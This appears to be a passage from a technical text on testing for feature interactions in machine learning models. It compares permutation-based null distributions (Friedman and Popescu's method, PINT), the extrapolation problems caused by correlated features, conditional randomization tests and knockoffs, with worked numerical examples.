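The R package *pre*, which fits models similar to Friedman and Popescu's, includes this procedure. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (Fokkema, 2020) applies it to a model that predicts depression scores from the personality scores, age and sex of 112 people. Fokkema compared the model with 100 null models and found no evidence that self-consciousness, openness to actions or positive emotions interacted with any other feature. The model's most important rule looks like an interaction between the first two, because it adds 2.84 points for people who score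 high on self-consciousness and low on openness to actions, but the rule by itself is not good evidence of one. With only 112 people, the test may have missed a real interaction.

The package generates ten null models by default, but R Documentation's *interact* advises at least 100. It warns that the error rates of these tests "have not yet been studied in detail". Friedman and Popescu's two examples show that the method can find strong interactions, but they do not measure how often it rejects a true null hypothesis.

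### The same method for neural networks

In *Gene–gene interaction detection with deep learning*, Cui, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2022) provide evidence about error rates for neural networks. Their network summarises the variants within each gene as a single number, then combines these numbers to predict a trait. The additive version adds up one contribution per gene. They permute the additive version's residuals, add them to its predictions, retrain the full network on the resulting values and compute Shapley interaction values between the genes.

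Cui and colleagues compared this procedure with two alternatives, permuting the trait itself and permuting the residuals without adding the main effects back. In simulations with six real interactions among ten genes, both alternatives produced null scores that were much too low, so most pairs without an interaction appeared significant. The full procedure correctly ruled out most of these pairs. In simulated traits with no interactions, its false positive rate closely matched the chosen p-value threshold.

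Adding the main effects back to the permuted residuals doesn't change the estimated product coefficient in a linear regression, but it does affect a neural network's interaction scores, because the main effects influence how the network learns to represent each gene. Without them, most of the signal is gone, and the network may learn very different representations or none at all. One can then infer little from its interaction scores about what the original network would have learned from additive data.

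Cui and colleagues applied the method to cholesterol levels in 424,389 participants of the UK Biobank, a large health study. They found 19 candidate interactions between genes, of which 10 percent were expected to be false. Nine of the 19 also appeared in an independent Finnish dataset of 4,620 people. The effects were small, raising the share of variance explained by 1.3 percent on average.

### When the null distribution is wrong

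These results depend on how well the artificial data imitate the real source without its interactions. An additive fit that misses part of the main effects turns that part into noise. Suppose the linear regression with a product term is again fitted to 100 cases of y = x1 + x2 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the additive fit shrinks both main effects from 1 to 0.5, the standard deviation of its residuals rises to about 1.2. The smaller main effects also reduce the denominator of H², so the average null H² rises from about 0.005 to about 0.03 through both errors. A product coefficient of 0.3, which is three standard errors from zero, would then have a p-value of about 0.2 instead of 0.003.

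An additive fit that follows the noise too closely leaves residuals that are too small, so the artificial data contain too little noise and the test rejects a true null too often. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.7 and the true noise has a standard deviation of 1, a test at the 5 percent level that uses the size of the product coefficient as its score would reject a true null about 17 percent of the time. One way to prevent this is to compute each case's residual from an additive model trained without that case.

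It is hard to tell from accuracy alone whether an additive fit is good enough. If the full model predicts better, the additive fit may have missed part of the main effects, or the target may contain interactions. Comparing several additive methods is more informative, because a better additive fit shows that the first one missed part of the main effects. Correlated features make the two explanations harder to tell apart, since missed curvature in one feature's effect can look like an interaction with another feature.

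Permutation tests also require the noise to have the same variance across inputs, as Anderson and ter Braak stress. Suppose three of the four combinations of two features have 100 cases each and noise with a standard deviation of 1, while the fourth has only 10 cases and a standard deviation of 3. The double difference of the averages has a true standard error of about 0.96. Permutation spreads the large residuals over all 310 cases, so the standard error under permutation is only about 0.40. A test at the 5 percent level would then reject a true null about 40 percent of the time. If the four combinations had equal numbers of cases, the two standard errors would agree.

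Good found a smaller distortion in a two-by-two design with five cases in each cell of one column and three in each cell of the other. The data were skewed, and the simulated effect included a doubling of their scale. There was no interaction, but at the 10 percent level permutation tests gave false positives 13 percent of the time and analysis of variance 18 percent.

House prices probably have unequal noise, because errors tend to be larger for expensive houses. Taking logarithms can make the noise more even, but it also changes the hypothesis. If a good location adds 20 percent to the price of every house, location and size interact in the price but not in its logarithm. Another option is to keep each residual with its own case and randomly flip its sign. This preserves differences in the amount of noise, but it assumes that positive and negative errors are equally likely.

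The analyst must repeat the training procedure for each artificial dataset, including any tuning. Suppose cross-validation selects deep trees on the original data because of a real interaction. On additive data it would often select shallower trees, which create fewer accidental interactions. Using deep trees for every null model would therefore raise the null scores and reduce the test's power. Choosing settings by their interaction scores is worse, because it can produce false positives. If an analyst tries five settings, keeps the model with the highest score and uses only that setting for the null models, the observed score is the largest of five, while each null score comes from one model. If the five scores were independent, a test at the 5 percent level would reject a true null 23 percent of the time.

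### Other kinds of models

The full model can be of any type as long as there is some way to estimate FA, because computing the interaction scores requires only the full model's predictions. Friedman and Popescu obtain the additive fit by restricting each tree to one split, but they say that other techniques for fitting additive models would also work. For example, an analyst could test a neural network using a generalised additive model, which fits a smooth curve for each feature and adds the curves up.

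This reply covers the choice of model but not the need for retraining. The analyst must have the original training data and be able to run the same training procedure many times. That rules out a commercial model available only through queries, and retraining a large neural network many times can be too expensive. The additive fit also affects the result, so two analysts who test the same model with different additive methods may get different p-values.

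## Permuting the outcome and retraining

An analyst can permute the outcomes themselves and retrain the model on them, which requires no additive fit and so no choice of additive method. Herbinger and colleagues published a procedure of this kind, PINT (permutation-based interaction detection), in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2024. The same set of retrained models can be used to test every feature. But permuting the outcomes removes the main effects along with the interactions, so PINT's error rate depends on whether a model learns more or fewer accidental interactions when the data also contain main effects.

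Permuting the outcome and retraining comes from work on feature importance. Random forests favour categorical features with many categories because these offer more ways to split the data, so such a feature can look important even when it is irrelevant. Altmann, Toloşi and colleagues (2010), in *Permutation importance*, corrected for this by permuting the outcomes to break their link with the features, retraining the model and recording each feature's importance. The analyst can then compare the original importance of a feature such as postcode with the importance it gets by chance. PINT uses the same procedure with a measure of interaction in place of importance.

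### Curves that are not parallel

An individual conditional expectation curve shows how the prediction for one case changes as one feature varies and the other features stay fixed. Partial dependence is the average of these curves over all cases. If x1 does not interact with any other feature, changing x1 has the same effect on every case's prediction, so the curves for x1 are parallel. PINT's statistic measures how far the curves are from parallel.

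To compute it for feature j, choose a grid of values t1, t2 and so on, and evaluate each case's curve at those values. Subtract from each curve its own mean, which gives a centred curve ci. Then add up the squared distances between the centred curves and their average, c̄:

Rj = Σi Σk [ci(tk) − c̄(tk)]²

The table works this out for x1 in two functions, with two cases that differ in x2 and a grid of −1 and 1.

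| Function | Case | Curve | Centred curve | Distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | x2 = −1 | −2, 0 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| x1 + x2 | x2 = 1 | 0, 2 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| x1 + x2 + x1x2 | x2 = −1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| x1 + x2 + x1x2 | x2 = 1 | −1, 3 | −2, 2 | −1, 1 |

The additive function's curves are parallel and coincide after centring, so R1 is 0. With the product term, one curve is flat and the other rises by 4, and R1 is 4. Centring is necessary because the main effect of x2 shifts whole curves up or down. Without centring, the additive function would also score 4.

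Averaged over cases and grid values, R1 is 1, the variance of x1x2. If the features are independent and the grid represents the data, this average equals the combined variance of all functional ANOVA terms that contain feature j and at least one other feature. The numerator of the one-against-all H-statistic measures the same quantity. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses this kind of variance to decide where to fit separate additive models, and likens it to the H-statistic. PINT's statistic also includes three-way terms, which the pairwise H-statistic can miss. It needs one prediction for each combination of case and grid value, so 500 cases and 20 grid values require 10,000 predictions per feature, compared with about 500,000 for the one-against-all H-statistic.

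Herbinger and colleagues define the statistic for two other descriptions of a feature's effect, accumulated local effects and Shapley values. Accumulated local effects divide the feature's range into intervals, and the statistic measures how much the change in prediction across an interval varies among the cases in that interval. For Shapley values, the statistic is the sum of squared distances between the cases' values and a smooth curve fitted through them. A Shapley value includes only half of each pair term and a third of each three-way term, so this version gives less weight to interactions among many features.

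### The procedure

PINT takes a dataset, a training procedure and a significance level α:

1. Train the model on the original data and compute Rj for every feature.
2. Permute the outcomes among the cases, leaving all the features in place.
3. Train the same kind of model on the permuted data and compute Rj for every feature again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 s times.
5. For each feature, sort the s scores from the retrained models in increasing order and take the one at position (s + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
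6. Flag the feature if its original score is higher than that.

With 100 permutations and α = 0.05, the position is 96. The test flags a feature only if at most four permuted scores are as large as its original score, which corresponds to a p-value of at most 5/101 under the formula that adds 1 to both counts. With 200 permutations, the position is 191.

Permuting the outcome preserves the correlations between features. It also removes the interactions of every feature at once, so 100 retrained models are enough for any number of features. Permuting one feature at a time would take 1,000 retrained models for ten features. Herbinger and colleagues rejected that alternative because of the extra computation and because it breaks the permuted feature's correlations with the others. Drawing the feature's new values conditionally on the other features would preserve the correlations but take even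 more computation.

### The type I error

If the outcome is unrelated to all the features, the outcomes are exchangeable and PINT is an ordinary permutation test. But the null hypothesis of interest is only that feature j has no interactions. Infinitely many data-generating processes satisfy it, with any combination of main effects, and permuting the outcome simulates only the one in which no feature has any effect. Herbinger and colleagues therefore call PINT a detection procedure and "not a formal statistical test".

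They do prove a limit on its errors. If feature j has no interactions in the target function, PINT flags it with probability at most α + ε, where

ε = max over t of [P(Rj > t with real outcomes) − P(Rj > t with permuted outcomes)]

For each threshold t, the bracket is the share of models trained on fresh samples from the real source that score above t, minus the share of models trained on permuted outcomes that do. The largest such difference at any threshold is ε. If 12 percent of models trained on the real, non-interacting data score above some threshold, but only 5 percent of models trained on permuted outcomes do, ε is at least 0.07. If high scores are never more likely with real data than with permuted outcomes, ε is zero and the type I error is at most α.

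Herbinger and colleagues expect ε to be zero in many cases, because most training procedures pick up fewer spurious effects when there are real ones to learn. They conjecture that PINT usually flags non-interacting features less often than its stated level. An example is a regression with a product term, fitted again to 100 balanced cases of y = x1 + x2 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, where each feature is −1 or 1. The estimated product coefficient has a standard error of 0.1. Permuting the outcomes turns both main effects into noise, which raises the standard deviation of the noise to 1.73 and the standard error of the coefficient to 0.173. A feature is then flagged only if its coefficient is more than about 0.34 from zero, which happens by chance less than once in 1,000 samples.

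The threshold can instead be too low when main effects create accidental interactions. Consider a single decision tree that keeps a split only if it clearly improves predictions for held-out cases. On permuted outcomes, hardly any split does, so most trees predict a constant and score 0. If at least 96 of 100 trees do, the threshold is 0. On real data from an additive target with strong main effects, the tree splits on x1 and then on x2, usually at slightly different points in the two branches. Its score is above 0, so PINT flags both features in nearly every sample, and ε is close to 0.95. This can happen even when the features are completely independent. In the neural networks for gene interactions, permuting the trait similarly produced null scores that were far too low.

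An analyst cannot tell from the bound which of these cases applies, because ε depends on how the model would behave on many new samples from the real source. Strong correlation between features can also make ε positive.

### When power approaches one

Herbinger and colleagues also prove that, as the sample grows, the probability of flagging a feature that does interact approaches 1 under two conditions. First, the predictions of models trained on permuted outcomes must converge to the average outcome at every input. Second, the feature's score in models trained on the real outcomes must stay above some fixed positive number with probability approaching 1. The threshold then falls to zero while the original score doesn't. The model only has to capture some of the interaction, even if it doesn't learn it accurately.

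A fully grown decision tree fails the first condition because a leaf with a single case reproduces that case's noise, however large the sample. Boosted trees with one split each fail the second because their curves are always parallel. The test may still have high power in such cases, but the proof does not guarantee it.

As the sample grows, the falling threshold can also make false positives more likely. This happens when the target is additive and the model's accidental interactions shrink more slowly than those of the models trained on permuted outcomes, so the threshold falls below them.

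### Simulations with independent features

Herbinger and colleagues tested PINT on 500 cases with four independent features, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The outcome was

y = βx1x2 + noise

with a noise standard deviation of 1 and 13 values of β from 0 to 3. The model was a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which fits smooth curved functions. They used 100 permutations and a 5 percent level, and repeated the whole experiment 1,000 times for each β and each version of the statistic.

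At β = 0, PINT flagged each of the four features close to 5 percent of the time. As β grew, it flagged x1 and x2 in nearly every repetition, while the rate for x3 and x4 fell to 0.

The rate falls because the real outcomes contain a signal that the support vector machine can fit. When β is large, its predictions depend mostly on x1 and x2 and hardly change with x3 or x4, so the curves for x3 and x4 are almost parallel. After the outcomes are permuted, no feature predicts them, and the machine fits chance patterns in all four. The permuted scores for x3 and x4 are therefore typically higher than the original scores, and their p-values cluster near 1. Permutation also makes the outcomes noisier. The product x1x2 has a variance of 1/9, so at β = 3 the interaction contributes a variance of 1, equal to that of the noise. Permutation turns the interaction into noise, which doubles the noise variance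 that the retrained models can fit.

This simulation does not test PINT's main weakness, because at every value of β the target has no main effects for the permutation to destroy. An additive fit would predict about zero everywhere, so permuting its residuals would give almost the same null distribution as permuting the outcome. At β = 0 the outcomes are exchangeable, so a rate near 5 percent follows from the permutation argument for any kind of model.

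Further simulations added main effects, with targets such as x1 + x2 + x3 − βx1x2 and β between 0.75 and 2. When the features were independent, the versions based on conditional curves and Shapley values practically always flagged x1 and x2 and practically never flagged x3 or x4, even though x3 had a main effect. The version based on accumulated local effects missed the interaction at β = 0.75, where it accounts for only about 6 percent of the target's variance. Results were similar for a target with curved main effects.

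These results support the conjecture that ε is often zero, but only for support vector machines and for data with either no noise or noise whose standard deviation is one tenth of the target's. In the noisy version, permuting the outcomes multiplies the noise variance by about 100, so the null scores are far higher than any score the support vector machine would produce by accident from the original data. A decision tree or a neural network could behave differently.

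### Which feature is the partner?

PINT flags features that interact but does not identify which features they interact with. For example, the functions x1x2 + x3x4 and x1x3 + x2x4 have different interacting pairs, but each feature has the same score in both if the features are independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1.

Herbinger and colleagues applied PINT to a support vector machine that classified 3,373 criminal defendants as having a high or low risk of violent reoffending. With 200 permutations, PINT flagged all five features: age, number of prior crimes, severity of the charge, ethnicity and gender. Any number of interacting pairs, from three to all ten possible, could produce this result.

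PINT was designed as a first step for another method, GADGET, which does help identify a feature's interaction partners. GADGET splits the cases into regions, choosing each split so that the features' effects vary as little as possible within a region. If splitting on x3 makes the curves for x1 parallel, x3 is probably the partner of x1. In a simulation where the slope of x1 was 3 for positive x3 and −3 otherwise, a single split at x3 = −0.003 removed almost 99 percent of the variation in the effect of x1. For the defendants, splits on age and then on prior crimes removed 86 percent of the variation across all five features.

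A bicycle rental example suggests that PINT can miss features that interact. The model was a random forest with ten features, and PINT flagged only the hour and whether it was a working day. The other eight had p-values close to 1. When Herbinger and colleagues let GADGET split on temperature anyway, the variation in the effect of the hour fell by a further 15 percent. They conclude that interactions can be asymmetric. However, the double difference is symmetric in the two features, so if temperature changes the effect of the hour, the hour also changes the effect of temperature. More likely, the hour interacts with temperature or something correlated with it, and the null scores were too high for PINT to detect this.

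SAILS, a method by Heiß and colleagues, looks for features that interact with x1 without retraining the model. It divides the range of x1 into intervals. Within each interval, it computes the slope of f along x1 for each case and fits an additive model that predicts these slopes from the other features. If x2 helps to predict the slopes, x1 and x2 interact in f. SAILS tests each feature's contribution with an F-test and combines the p-values across intervals. Heiß and colleagues treat the results as a heuristic because the slopes come directly from f and lack the random errors that an F-test assumes. In a boosted-tree model of electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, SAILS detected interactions between solar radiation and all six other features, with approximate p-values between 10⁻²⁵⁰ and 10⁻⁹. These p-values are strong evidence about f, but they do not show whether a model trained on another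 sample would have the same interactions.

### Reusing the retrained models for pairs

Once PINT has retrained its models, an analyst can score a pair of features in each one and compare those scores with the pair's score in the original model. Friedman and Popescu reuse their retrained models in the same way. The only extra computation is prediction. Computing the mean squared double difference over 300 draws takes about 121,000 predictions per pair for the original model and 100 retrained ones.

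The pairwise H-statistic would be a poor choice here because its denominator includes the main effects, which permuted outcomes lack. In the regression with balanced features, the retrained models' coefficients for x1, x2 and x1x2 are all noise with equal variance. H² is the squared x1x2 coefficient divided by the sum of the three squared coefficients. Across the retrained models, it averages 1/3 and exceeds 0.90 in 5 percent of them, whatever the sample size. The function x1 + x2 + x1x2 also has an H² of 1/3, so the test would almost never detect its interaction, even with a million cases. A score without the denominator avoids this problem.

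Testing a pair of features also requires assuming that real interactions between other pairs don't affect the size of an accidental one. In the target x1x3 + x2x3, x1 and x2 do not interact, but a model that learns the two real interactions may create an accidental one between x1 and x2. Permuting the outcome removes both real interactions, so the retrained models can't be used to measure how large the accidental one would be. An additive fit that rules out only the interaction under test can keep both real ones.

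### Comparison with keeping an additive fit

Both methods retrain the full model equally often, so they need about the same amount of compute. Friedman and Popescu's procedure also trains one additive model, which usually adds little. PINT is simpler to apply and avoids errors from a poor additive fit. It also works unchanged for yes-or-no outcomes, because a permuted list of labels still contains only valid labels. But PINT requires the analyst to assume that the missing main effects do not make accidental interactions smaller. Neither method accounts for unequal noise, because both spread it evenly over the cases.

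PINT's null distribution may be too wide even when its assumption holds. Suppose the true product coefficient in the regression example is 0.3, three times its standard error. At the 5 percent level, a test that permutes the residuals of a correct additive fit detects the interaction about 83 percent of the time, but a test that permutes the outcomes detects it only about 33 percent of the time. Larger main effects would widen this gap.

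Permuting outcomes is much riskier if the statistic responds directly to main effects. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) examines audits of how language models treat people who belong to two social groups. Many such audits flag a combination if it is further from a reference group than either identity alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the effects simply add up, a Muslim woman is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference, further than either identity alone, even though the identities don't interact. Shuffling the identities among the people removes both main effects, so the 5-point distance looks significant.

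Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets without interactions, each with 738 combinations. The usual criterion with shuffled identities flagged an average of 66.1 combinations per dataset. Their own method, which measures each combination's distance from an additive fit and permutes the residuals as Freedman and Lane did, flagged an average of 0.09. The two methods differ in both the statistic and the null distribution, so the gap does not show how many of the false positives come from shuffling alone. The statistic certainly matters. When they added real interactions to the data and used the additive null for both criteria, the usual one found 32 percent of the interactions and their own found 84 percent. PINT's statistic is less vulnerable to main effects because it is zero for any additive f, so they can influence it only through training.

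An analyst could check PINT's assumption by generating data from an additive fit, training the model on them and comparing the scores with those from permuted outcomes. If the additive data produce higher scores, ε is probably positive. But the scores from models trained on such data already form Friedman and Popescu's null distribution, so using that distribution directly makes more sense whenever a good additive fit is available.

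## How correlated features produce false interactions

An additive model has an H-statistic of zero even when its features are correlated, but correlation can lead training to produce a non-additive model when the target is additive. The product of two nearly identical features is almost equal to the square of either one, so a model may learn the product instead of the square. Correlated training data also leave large regions of the input space empty. A flexible model's predictions are unreliable in those regions, and most interaction scores are computed using predictions there. The resulting interactions exist in the trained model f but not in the target function.

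### A curve that looks like a product

Suppose x1 has a standard normal distribution, x2 equals x1 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the target is x1². The target does not depend on x2 at all. But if e is the noise rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, then

x1x2 = x1(x1 + 0.1e) = x1² + 0.1x1e

The last term has a variance of 0.01 and the target has a variance of 2, so the product x1x2 reproduces the target x1² with an error of only 0.5 percent of the target's variance. But only the product has an interaction. Every double difference of x1² is zero, while the double difference of x1x2 is 4 when both features move from −1 to 1. H² for x1x2 is 1 because both separate effects are flat.

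Accuracy distinguishes the two functions only in large samples. Suppose the outcome is the target plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a regression estimates what share of the curve to express as x1x2 rather than x1². The standard error of this share is about 10/√n. With 100 cases it is 1, which is too large to distinguish a share of 0 from a share of 1. With 10,000 cases it is 0.1.

Developers often train neural networks with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which favours a mixture of the two features. A weight of 1 on x1 adds 1 to the penalty, but a weight of 0.5 on each of x1 and x2 adds only 0.5 in total and carries almost the same information. The network therefore tends to use the average of the two features, and the square of that average is (x1² + 2x1x2 + x2²)/4, which contains the product x1x2.

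Friedman and Popescu discuss the same problem in decision trees. A tree approximates a curve in x1 by splitting on x1 repeatedly. After a split at x1 = 1, the next useful split may be at x1 = 1.5. But because the features are correlated, a split at x2 = 1.5 separates nearly the same cases, and which one looks better is down to chance. If the tree splits on x2, the resulting rule involves both features.

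Friedman and Popescu discourage such rules by making trees more likely to reuse features. Normally, each node splits on the feature that most improves the tree's predictions. The modified version first multiplies the improvement by a number κ, greater than 1, for every feature already used on the path to that node. With κ = 1.1, an improvement of 10 from splitting on x1 again counts as 11 and beats an improvement of 10.3 from x2. A feature with a strong real interaction might give an improvement of 15, and the tree would still split on it. The near-copy x2 can still enter the model through other trees, or through branches that have not split on x1. Friedman and Popescu recommend the largest κ that does not reduce accuracy on held-out data.

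The incentive works only for tree-based models, and Friedman and Popescu say it is less effective against associations other than collinearity. They therefore also rely on their null distribution, which permutes the residuals of an additive fit. The artificial data keep both the curve and the near-copy, so the retrained models can produce the same false interaction as the original model, which raises the null scores. PINT's retrained models have no curve to express as a product, so its threshold doesn't account for this kind of false interaction.

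### Predictions far from the data

Permuting x1 combines one case's x1 with another case's x2, and partial dependence does the same. In the near-copy example, the two features typically differ by about 0.1 in real cases but by about 1.4 after a permutation, so nearly all of the altered cases lie far from the training data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy. Measuring the importance of pregnancy by permutation means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

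To show what flexible models do in such regions, they simulated 200 cases with y = x1 plus a little noise. A second feature, x2, had a correlation of 0.9 with x1 but no effect on y. They trained 100 random forests on data of this kind. Among the training cases, the forests' average prediction depended almost entirely on x1. In the two empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, it depended on both. Each tree has to extend one of its leaves into the corner. Some trees extend a leaf from the cases where both features are high, and others from the cases where both are low, so the forest's prediction is a mixture of the two. The effect of x2 is therefore close to zero near the data and positive in the corners. Because this effect depends on x1, the forests show an interaction between the two features, although y is just x1 plus noise.

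The average prediction of 100 neural networks was reasonable, but individual networks disagreed much more in the empty corners than near the data. A single network can therefore have a large interaction there that another network, trained on a new sample, lacks.

In a larger simulation, Hooker and Mentch used 2,000 cases and a linear target with ten features, and gave x1 and x2 a correlation of 0.9. With a random forest or a neural network, permutation importance ranked these two above three other features with the same coefficient, and often above a feature whose coefficient was 20 percent larger. The errors require both correlated features and a flexible model. A linear regression ranked the features correctly because it extends the same slopes into regions without training data.

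*Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), a later version of the paper, states in its subtitle that "variable importance requires at least one more model". Permuting a feature in a single trained model is not enough to measure its importance. One can instead retrain the predictor without the feature, or model the feature's relationship to the others.

A regression with product terms can also extrapolate badly. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with all pairwise products to the Boston housing data. It explained about 92 percent of the variance in house values on test data. Permuting the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the house values is only 84. A permutation that kept the feature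 consistent with the others raised the error by 0.72.

The same regression gave absurd Shapley values, such as $448,000 for the property tax rate in a neighbourhood where the median house value was $8,800. The calculation averaged the model's predictions over altered inputs, and some of those predictions were as low as minus $1 million. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected because it predicts averages of training outcomes, which cannot fall outside the range of those outcomes. Shapley interaction values also use predictions for altered inputs.

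### When the partner is a near-copy

Extrapolation can also lead an analyst to the wrong interacting feature. Herbinger and colleagues repeated their simulation in which the slope of x1 changes from −3 to 3 when x3 becomes positive, but made x1 equal to x3 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the two features were identical, the interaction would reduce to 3|x1|, a V-shaped curve in one feature. The interaction differs from that curve only when x1 and x3 have opposite signs, which happens in about 10 percent of the data. A neural network trained on 500 simulated cases still explained 92 percent of the variance on new data, but its conditional expectation curves extended far into regions with no data, such as low x1 with high x3.

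They measured the consequences with GADGET, their region-splitting method. The correct first split is again on x3. With 1,000 cases and correlations up to 0.7, GADGET chose x3 in all 30 repetitions, whichever method it used to describe the features' effects. With a neural network and a correlation of 0.9, it chose x3 in only 70 percent of repetitions when using partial dependence, compared with 97 percent using Shapley values and 100 percent using accumulated local effects. The network's squared error was 0.104, close to the noise variance of 0.09, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

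PINT's results under correlation are mixed. In the most favourable experiment, the target was x1 + x2 + x3 − 2x1x2 without noise, and x3 was a near-copy of x2, with a correlation of about 0.9. A model could easily learn part of the interaction as one between x1 and x3. With 300 or 500 rows, PINT never flagged x3 in 30 repetitions. It flagged x1 and x2 every time, except for a few misses by the version based on accumulated local effects. Depending on the threshold, an analyst using the H-statistic might have counted x3 as interacting.

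Thirty repetitions without a false positive show only that the error rate is likely below about 10 percent. Herbinger and colleagues ran further simulations with 1,000 repetitions, 500 rows and several strengths of interaction. With linear main effects, the false positive rate never exceeded 5 percent, even at the high correlation, though weak interactions became harder to detect.

PINT failed when the near-copy, x3, made the interaction easier to learn. The target was βx1·exp(x2) plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and x3 was almost equal to exp(x2). A support vector machine can fit the product x1x3 more easily than the true function. If β is 1, using x3 in place of exp(x2) adds only about 0.003 to the noise variance of 1. PINT flagged x3 in more than 5 percent of the 1,000 repetitions, although x3 has no effect in the target. It had detected a real interaction but attributed it to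 the wrong feature. More permutations would not help, because the model does use x3.

PINT also produced too many false positives when the main effects were curved and the correlation was high. The target was x1² + x2³ + exp(x3) − βx1x2, with x3 again a near-copy of x2. The version based on partial dependence did worst, and its error rate rose with β. Herbinger and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation, because the predictions of a model that has learned curved effects oscillate more outside the data. The model probably also contributed to the errors by expressing the curves in x2 and x3 as products of the two features. At a correlation of about 0.5, the versions based on partial dependence and Shapley values made no errors.

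### Keeping the queries close to the data

The simplest way to avoid impossible combinations is to permute a feature only among similar rows. In the near-copy example, one could group the 500 rows into x2 intervals 0.1 wide and shuffle x1 within each group. The shuffled values would stay about as close to x2 as the original ones. But a group near x2 = 0 would contain about 20 rows, and a group near x2 = 2 only about three. Wider groups would hold more rows but bring back the extrapolation. Matching on three features, with ten intervals for each, would create 1,000 groups for 500 rows.

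Conditional permutation also does not fix the loss-based measure of interaction, which was −2 for the additive function x1 + x2 at a correlation of 0.5. Permuting each feature conditionally on the other lowers each feature's individual loss increase from 2 to 1.5, while the joint increase stays at 6, so the measure becomes 1.5 + 1.5 − 6 = −3.

A regression can replace the groups. This method predicts x1 from the other features, permutes the residuals and adds them back to the predictions, much as Freedman and Lane did with outcomes. Some of the new values can still fall outside the feature's range. To prevent this, Borgonovo and colleagues convert each feature's ranks to the corresponding values of a normal distribution, permute the residuals on that scale and convert back. They prove that the new rows follow the original distribution if the features have a Gaussian copula, which means that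 the features are jointly normal after this conversion. Real data may not meet this condition.

Conditioning also changes what importance means. In the linear target with ten features, x1 has a coefficient of 1 whatever its correlation with x2. But its true conditional importance falls from 0.167 to 0.033 as that correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, because most of what x1 contributes can then be predicted from x2. Chen and colleagues describe conditional measures as true to the data rather than to the model.

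Accumulated local effects stay close to the data by moving each case only to the two ends of its own interval of x1, which makes the resulting score less sensitive to false products. For f = x1x2, the slope along x1 equals x2. This slope has a variance of about 1 across all cases, but only 0.01 among cases with nearly the same x1. The score for a real interaction between near-copies would shrink by the same factor, so the test has less power. The choice of intervals also matters, because intervals 0.5 wide would move some cases well outside the data in this example, while very narrow ones would contain few cases. Herbinger and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to the intervals may explain why this version of PINT missed weak interactions.

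### Conditional randomization and knockoffs

The conditional randomization test uses conditional sampling to test the null hypothesis that the outcome is independent of x1 given the other features. The analyst repeatedly replaces the x1 column with random draws from the distribution of x1 given the other features, and recomputes a statistic each time. If the null hypothesis is true and the draws come from the correct distribution, the real column is exchangeable with the artificial ones, so the p-value is valid for any sample size.

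The difficulty is that the conditional distribution is usually unknown. Salem (2026), in *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test*, estimates it with TabPFN, a transformer trained in advance on a large collection of synthetic tables. Given the rows of a new table, TabPFN predicts a full probability distribution for a missing value without further training. The test works as follows:

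1. Use 80 percent of the rows to let TabPFN predict the outcome from all the features, and compute the average log-likelihood of the actual outcomes in the other 20 percent.
2. Use the same 80 percent to let TabPFN predict x1 from the other features. For each held-out row, obtain 200 quantiles of the predicted distribution.
3. Replace x1 in each held-out row with one of its quantiles, chosen at random, and recompute the average log-likelihood with the same model of the outcome.
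4. Repeat the third step 1,000 times, and compute the p-value from the number of artificial columns that do at least as well as the real one.

Salem ran the test five times on each of eleven simulated datasets. In eight of them, it detected every relevant feature every time. The highest false positive rate was 10 percent, in a dataset where x2 was a near-copy of the only relevant feature. This was 2 false positives in 20 tests, since each of the four irrelevant features was tested five times. If the tests were independent, a valid test at the 5 percent level would produce at least two false positives about a quarter of the time. Salem suggests that errors in the estimated conditional distribution may have caused the false positives, but five runs are too few to determine whether they did.

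In another dataset, the outcome was sin(x1) plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the only other feature, x2, was x1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The test never detected x1. Once x2 is known, x1 can vary by only about 0.1, so replacing it hardly changes the predictions. The test found x1 every time in the dataset with the 10 percent error rate, even though that dataset uses the same formula for x2. However, Salem gives the correlation between x1 and x2 in that dataset as about 0.7, while the formula implies 0.995. A correlation of 0.7 would make x1 much easier to detect.

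The test examines single features, not interactions. It detected both features of an exclusive-or pattern in every run, so it can find features that matter only in combination. But it would also reject the null hypothesis for both features of x1 + x2, which do not interact, because replacing x1 removes its main effect along with any interaction. The test needs a moderate amount of computation. Nothing has to be retrained, but each feature needs its own conditional model and 1,000 rounds of prediction.

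Knockoffs are artificial copies of the features that the analyst constructs together, without looking at the outcome. Swapping any feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged. The analyst trains one model on both sets and counts a real feature as relevant only if it scores clearly higher than its knockoff. This takes far less training than building a null distribution by retraining the model, and it can limit the share of false discoveries when testing many features.

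However, knockoffs require a model of the joint distribution of all the features, and the choice of method can change the result. In the Boston regression, Borgonovo and colleagues obtained an importance of 54 for the zoning feature with Gaussian knockoffs, but 0.72 when they permuted residuals. Knockoffs also lose power when features are nearly identical. If x1 has a correlation of 0.995 with x2, its knockoff must have the same correlation with x2, so x1 and its knockoff must have a correlation of at least 0.98, which makes them hard to distinguish in a model.

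### What the data cannot decide

No sampling method can supply information that the data lack. Suppose the target is x1x3, where x3 is independent of the other features and has a variance of 1, and x2 is again x1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then x1x3 and x2x3 typically differ by only about 0.1. If the outcome has noise with a standard deviation of 1, it takes about 400 cases to separate the two explanations by two standard errors. If the noise in x2 has a standard deviation of 0.01, it takes 40,000. If x1 and x2 are the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, no sample is large enough to separate them.

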